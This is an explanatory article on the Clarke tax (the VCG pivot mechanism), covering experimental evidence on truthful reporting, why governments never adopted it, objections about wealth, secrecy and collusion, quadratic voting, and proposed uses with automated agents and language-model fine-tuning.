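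To check whether people were merely obeying the experimenter, Masuda and colleagues also gave the same advice in an auction where winners pay their own bids and honesty is not the best strategy. The advice had much less effect there. In the Vickrey auction, more than 60% of subjects had got every question right on a quiz about the rules, so many people who understood the rules still didn't see that honesty was best.

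Advice would not help if people disliked the incentives themselves. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed experiments on mechanisms that are supposed to make honesty the best choice. They distinguish between watching how people behave in a mechanism and testing directly how they respond to its incentives. Their main example is the payment schemes researchers use to get people to report their beliefs honestly, and they found that the most popular schemes discourage honesty. The results with payoff tables are more encouraging for the Clarke tax, since people became more honest when they could see its incentives clearly.

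### How often does the right option win?

Groups can make the right decision even when many reports are false. In the half of Cason and colleagues' experiment that tested the pivot mechanism, 150 of 180 pairs built the project, although both partners played a dominant strategy in only 90.

More than half of the 625 possible combinations of reports were Nash equilibria, and in 165 of these the pair wrongly rejected the project. Saijo and Yamato therefore had reason to expect worse results, since a pair learning by trial and error might have become stuck at one of these 165 equilibria. Only one pairing reached such an equilibrium. In the other 29 failures, at least one partner could have earned more by choosing a different number.

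Healy tested a VCG mechanism in which groups of five chose a quantity of a public good over many rounds. Each person knew only their own preferences. He compared it with voluntary contributions, a proportional tax, the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, and a mechanism Mark Walker designed to be efficient at a Nash equilibrium. The VCG mechanism was the most efficient of the five. Only half of the reports under it were exactly truthful, but most of the rest were close to reports that would have earned the person just as much as the truth.

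Healy found that people tended to choose whatever would have worked best against the others' average reports over the last few rounds. This fits with Kawagoe and Mori's explanation, because someone who learns this way has no reason to stop making a false report that does not lower their payoff. It also helps explain how the other mechanisms performed. Greenberg and colleagues had doubted in 1977 that people would find the equilibrium of the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, but Healy's subjects came close to it. Under Walker's mechanism, their choices did not settle, and they often ended up with less than they started with.

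Homma and colleagues compared the pivot mechanism with voluntary contributions, a simpler rule under which each partner offers a contribution and the pair builds the project if the offers cover its cost. Otherwise both get their money back. When the researchers explained the rules, they found no significant difference in how often pairs made the right decision. In separate sessions, they replaced the explanation with payoff tables, and the pivot mechanism did significantly better. Pairs using it built the project in at least 370 of 400 pairings, compared with 316 under voluntary contributions. The 2018 working paper covered only the payoff-table design, so its results favored the pivot mechanism more clearly on this measure than those of the published study.

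### Are people better off after the tax?

In the pivot half of Cason and colleagues' experiment, the project brought a total gain of 2, but an honest pair paid a Clarke tax of 6 to get it. In the payoff tables, an honest pair earned a total of 420 points, while a pair that wrongly rejected the project without triggering a tax earned 476.

Homma and colleagues found that voluntary contributions produced significantly higher total earnings than the pivot mechanism and were significantly better at ensuring that neither partner lost money. This was true whether subjects received the rules or the payoff tables. Under voluntary contributions, most people settled on offers of 8 from the low-value partner and 12 from the high-value partner, which exactly covered the cost and left each partner 1 point better off.

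The Clarke tax could not have matched this result even if everyone had been honest. An honest pair loses half of its 2-point gain to the tax, and the low-value partner ends up 1 point worse off than without the project. The researchers concluded that voluntary contributions are the better choice in practice.

That conclusion may not extend far beyond their setting. Both partners knew what the project was worth to the other, so they could easily find a fair way to split the cost. There were only two of them, and neither valued the project at its full cost, so each also knew that it would fail without their contribution.

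Voluntary contributions have done worse in other experiments. Homma and colleagues' working paper cites a 1999 study by Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson in which groups using a similar rule made the right decision only about half the time, whether or not people knew one another's values.

Groups also do poorly when there is no fixed cost to reach. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993) describes a typical experiment in which four students receive $5 each and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the giver. Contributions usually total 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, and they tend to fall when people repeat the game. In one early experiment that Healy describes, the group's payoffs fell from 50% of the maximum in the first round to 9% by the fifth.

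### What happens when people can talk?

Most of these experiments kept subjects from communicating, which made it hard for them to collude. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) studied groups that chose among several options, some of which set one part of the group against the other. Members knew each other's preferences, and one of the two subgroups had a simple way to manipulate the result, which required all its members to make the same false report.

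The researchers found little sign of collusion when members could not talk to each other, but people did collude once members of each subgroup were allowed to communicate. This supports the concern about trade unions and business associations. Experiments in which subjects cannot talk therefore probably underestimate how often people would collude in a real town or committee.

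## Why was it not adopted, and what was taken up instead?

No public body is known to have used the Clarke tax for a binding decision. The closest known case is Tideman's trial with college fraternities, which used it to make real decisions. *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money*, a critique on a website that promotes a rival voting method, reports that Tideman paid the fraternities to use the process for about a year and then polled the members. They preferred ordinary plurality voting by 108 to 56 because the new process took more administrative work. They also favoured, by 112 to 42, using the new process for any issue whose proposer would pay a fee to cover that work, but nobody paid the fee in the following year.

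This poll is the best direct evidence of why people who had tried the tax gave it up. There is no comparable evidence from governments, because legislatures do not record why they never considered an idea. Most explanations of why governments ignored the tax are therefore inferred from its known weaknesses.

Related rules have done better in auctions. Facebook, for example, has sold advertising space with a VCG auction. A seller can keep the money that winners pay, whereas a town using the Clarke tax has to get rid of it. Bidders also choose to take part, and the losers pay nothing.

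### Clarke's attempts in government

Clarke spent most of his working life in places where he might have promoted the tax. In *Waiting for Turgot*, Clarke (2000) recalls helping to stop a plan for an airport in Lake Michigan while he worked for the Illinois state government. According to a Cato Institute obituary, he later went to Washington, where he worked on the Nixon administration's wage and price controls, which he disliked, and then moved to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and reviews regulations. He helped with airline deregulation and became an authority on analyzing proposed rules before retiring in 2004. The obituary credits him with considerable influence, but not with persuading any agency to use his tax.

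He came nearest in a fight over airport slots, which are rights to land or take off at a particular time. From 1969 the government limited flights at four crowded airports, and committees of airlines divided up the slots. The committees usually agreed at first, but deadlocked as deregulation brought in new competitors. OMB wanted to auction the slots, but the airlines feared that as many as 4,200 slots might cost them over $1 billion, more than a tenth of the industry's capitalization. In the end, the government let the airlines keep the slots they had and trade them with one another.

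Clarke regarded this episode as the first significant attempt to apply incentive mechanisms to a large allocation problem. It shows a political obstacle that the Clarke tax would also face, although it did not test the tax itself, because only one airline can use a slot at a time and so a slot is not a public good. The political scientists William Riker and Itai Sened defended the outcome, arguing that owners of tradable rights use them productively. Clarke and Tideman objected that past use of a common resource should not entitle the airlines to its scarcity value. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should get the money, and making a mechanism efficient does not settle that question.

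Clarke's proposals for the tax itself concerned federal grants. Congress would set the initial allocations, and regions, states and cities would then report what different uses of the money were worth to them. In one of Clarke's invented examples, New York State considers moving $100 million of transport money from its urban areas to the rest of the state. Keeping the money in the urban areas would be worth $10 million to New York City and $10 million to other places that use its airports. Moving it would be worth $15 million to the rest of the state. The money stays because the total value of keeping it is $20 million, against $15 million for moving it. Without the city's report, the value of keeping it would have been only $10 million and the money would have moved, so the city gives up the $5 million difference from its grant.

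A vote among governments would avoid several problems of a vote among citizens. Governments have staff who can estimate benefits, each has a real chance of being pivotal, and the Treasury can collect the tax by reducing a grant. Clarke (1997), in *Geoism and the Practice of Public Economics*, also suggested using the mechanism in congressional committees, though he admitted that this "may seem initially farfetched". He thought state infrastructure banks, which lend for transport projects, were a more practical place to start. None of these proposals is known to have gone further. Clarke later complained that lecturers taught the tax and then dismissed it because of practical "difficulties".

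### Too little at stake

One of these difficulties is that people in a large electorate have little incentive to report their preferences carefully. Tideman and Tullock were unsure whether this hurt their process more than it hurt ordinary voting. Their process gives people a somewhat stronger incentive, but it also requires more from them than a yes or no.

In 1982, Howard Margolis estimated that the expected Clarke tax on a typical voter in a large election is 0.00001 of a penny, far less than the value of the time it takes to vote. People who take part must therefore have other motives, such as a sense of duty or the pleasure of supporting a cause. Margolis objected that the values they report could reflect these motives more than what the project is worth to them.

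Majority rule has the same weakness, but it limits the damage because a careless voter still has only one vote. Under the Clarke tax, a voter who feels strongly about a cause can report $1,000 instead of $100 and will almost certainly pay nothing.

Green and Laffont had already proposed to remedy this in 1977 by asking only a random sample of the population. If opinion is evenly divided, cutting the number of people who report from a million to 10,000 makes each of them about ten times as likely to be pivotal. With fewer people to instruct, the authority could also explain the rule to them properly. But the sample might not reflect what the whole population wants, and most citizens would have no say.

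### Rich and poor

The dollar value a person reports depends on how much they care and how much money they have. A banker who would be slightly annoyed by a new bus route might truthfully report a larger sum than a cleaner who would save an hour a day by using it.

Listokin (2015), in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves "Pivotal Mechanism" as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control*, considers this a good argument against replacing citizens' votes with the mechanism, because democracies presume that people count equally. He thinks the objection matters less in companies, which already put economic interests first. A company would still have to check that people could afford the amounts they reported.

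Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, proposed replacing the monetary tax with risk. The authority would choose two events, one better than the other, such that the difference between them matters about equally to everyone. A person who owed a larger tax would face a higher chance of the worse event. The difference would have to matter more to each person than the public decision itself, so a town could hardly impose such a lottery for a decision as small as buying a street light.

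### Paying to keep your own house

Tideman and Tullock considered a proposal to tear down one person's house and make a park. Under the Clarke tax, if the neighbours report a larger gain than the owner's loss, she loses the house and receives nothing. They noted that majority rule can also take people's property, and that a constitution could limit either method, for example by allowing such a proposal only if the owner would get reasonable compensation.

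Those limits would matter even when the owner wins. Suppose the house is worth $300,000 to her and the neighbours say the park is worth $250,000 to them. She keeps her house, but she is pivotal and owes a Clarke tax of $250,000. Listokin gives a similar example from company law, in which a controlling shareholder proposes a deal that brings him $40 and costs the other shareholder $60. The other shareholder can stop it only by paying $40.

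Clarke wanted to screen out proposals that mainly move money from one group to another. Under his threshold test, a proposal would pass only if its net benefit were at least a set proportion of the losses it caused. If that proportion were 20%, a change with a net gain of about $5 million would fail if it overrode $56 million of opposition. He was also interested in Bailey's plan for compensating losers, under which a citizen charged $500 for a useless project might get up to half of that back. These protections would make the process fairer but harder to explain.

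### Bills and secret ballots

An authority cannot send someone a Clarke tax bill without knowing how that person voted. Anyone who sees resident 1's $70 bill can also tell that she wanted the light and reported at least $70.

Some voters would also fail to pay. The authority could ask everyone for a deposit, but the *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock* critique points out that this would cost most people more than the tax. If a voter has a 1 in 40,000 chance of having to pay, one day's lost interest on the deposit, at 1% a year, would exceed the expected tax.

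The auction researcher Michael Rothkopf raised further problems of trust in a 2007 paper that gave thirteen reasons why the VCG mechanism is impractical. Among them are that honest bids reveal valuable private information, which others could later use against the bidder, and that a dishonest auctioneer can invent bids to raise the price. A dishonest clerk could do the same in the lane. If he told resident 1 that her neighbours' reports added up to −$79 instead of −$70, she would still get the light but would owe $9 more. She could check the bill only by seeing her neighbours' reports, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent.

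These are reasons to expect resistance, but no government is known to have rejected the tax because of them. A tax office already keeps people's income records confidential, and it could do the same with these reports.

### An unfamiliar rule

The experiments showed that many people who understand the rules still do not see why they should be honest. Even admirers can get the rules wrong. The Cato Institute obituary describes three people who value a $3,000 bridge at $1,500, $1,000 and $750, and says each would pay the amount they bid. Under that rule, the first person could bid $1,250 and still get the bridge, saving $250 by lying. Under the real rule, with equal cost shares, she would pay $1,250 with either bid, made up of her $1,000 share and a $250 Clarke tax.

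Voting also has the advantage of already being established. Listokin notes that Delaware's corporate law, which governs many American companies, refers repeatedly to votes and elections and provides for no other method. He argues that voting may owe some of its popularity to this legal status rather than to its efficiency. People have also had centuries to learn voting's faults and work around them, while the pivot mechanism remains largely untested.

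Listokin therefore suggested that the law should offer the mechanism as an option, perhaps starting with blocks of flats whose owners share the running costs. The owners could use it to choose between a smaller and a larger budget. Several objections to using it in a public vote would be weaker there, because the owners are few, easy to identify and already making a decision about money.

### Quadratic voting

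Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed in the 2010s, also lets people express how strongly they feel. Voters buy as many votes as they like and pay the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and four cost $16. Tideman and Plassmann trace the method back to Vickrey and Clarke, and show that all these mechanisms make people bear the marginal cost of their actions.

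Suppose each resident of the lane thinks that an extra vote has a 10% chance of changing the decision about the street light. An extra vote is then worth $8 to resident 1. She buys four, because beyond that point each additional fraction of a vote costs her more than $8 per vote. If the others reason in the same way, the result is:

| Resident | Net value of the light | Votes | Payment under quadratic voting | Clarke tax |
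|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$80 | 4 for | $16.00 | $70 |
| 2 | −$40 | 2 against | $4.00 | $0 |
| 3 | −$30 | 1.5 against | $2.25 | $0 |

The light wins 4 votes to 3.5. Everyone pays something, but nobody gets a $70 bill, and the usual proposal is to return the money to the voters. But people again have to guess what others will do. If resident 2 thinks an extra vote has a 15% chance of changing the decision, he buys three votes and the light loses 4.5 to 4.

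In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used the method to rank spending bills. Each member received 100 tokens to use instead of money, so wealthier members had no advantage. But because the tokens had no other use, they showed only how much a member cared about one bill compared with another.

*For Love and/or Money* (Soule, 2013) describes a couple who make household decisions by paying each other. They first used tokens of their own, called yootles, but these didn't work either, and they switched to dollars. Their system is not a Clarke tax, because the money goes from one partner to the other.

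Quadratic voting also rewards people for dividing a purchase of votes among themselves. Four votes cost one person $16, but four people who buy one vote each pay $4 in total.

### No project, no payment

Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* stays closer to Clarke's design but also requires that nobody pay if nothing is produced. The Clarke tax breaks this rule because resident 2 would owe $50 if his report stopped the purchase of the light.

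Fryxell's cost-sharing pivotal mechanism meets the requirement while keeping honesty a dominant strategy and choosing the efficient option. It also nearly balances the budget when the population is large. It relies on a government with the power to tax, and it removes one of the features of the Clarke tax that are hardest to defend in public. But people in a large population would still have little reason to report carefully.

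### Automated agents and language models

In 1991 the computer scientists Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed the Clarke tax as a way for automated agents to agree on what to do together. Each agent would report how much it valued each option instead of negotiating. A program can easily calculate thousands of these values, so even a tiny expected tax may justify the effort. Its designer can also read the proof that honest reporting is the best strategy and program it to report honestly. Ephrati and Rosenschein still expected practical difficulties.

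Researchers have applied the same idea to language models that serve people with different preferences. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers several groups that each submit a reward model, a program that scores possible answers according to the group's preferences. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high combined scores. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. If it understates its score for an answer it likes less, the trained model becomes more likely to give the answers it prefers. The paper's remedy is an extension of VCG payments.

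*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) studies advertisers who want to influence a language model's replies. A VCG mechanism would have to find the exact best outcome among all possible ones, which is not feasible here, although in the lane it only required adding up three numbers. The paper proposes MOSAIC, which generates a limited number of candidate replies and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher combined scores. A different payment rule keeps honesty a dominant strategy, and the results approach the ideal as the system generates more candidates.

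The agents may also lack stable preferences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a theorem about language-model agents whose preferences depend on their prompts. For any payment scheme, there is some combination of prompts under which honest reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent. This is consistent with the original proof, which assumes that each participant has one fixed set of values, but a designer cannot take that assumption for granted when an agent reports on a person's behalf.

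Automation does not remove the advantage of wealth. That may be acceptable among advertisers, who expect to pay for influence, but it is a serious problem if payments decide whose values shape a model that the public uses. Equal token budgets would help but would have the same drawback as in Colorado.

Collusion may become easier, because programs can coordinate quickly and one person can run many of them. Suppose resident 2 could enter the vote on the street light through two accounts, each reporting −$100. The four reports would add up to −$150, and removing either of his accounts would leave −$50. Neither account would be pivotal, so he would stop the light without paying any tax or relying on an accomplice who might let him down. Listokin saw the same danger in letting shareholders report separately for each share, and proposed a strict limit of one report per person. An online service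 that lets people open accounts under any name cannot enforce that limit the way a town can with its electoral roll.
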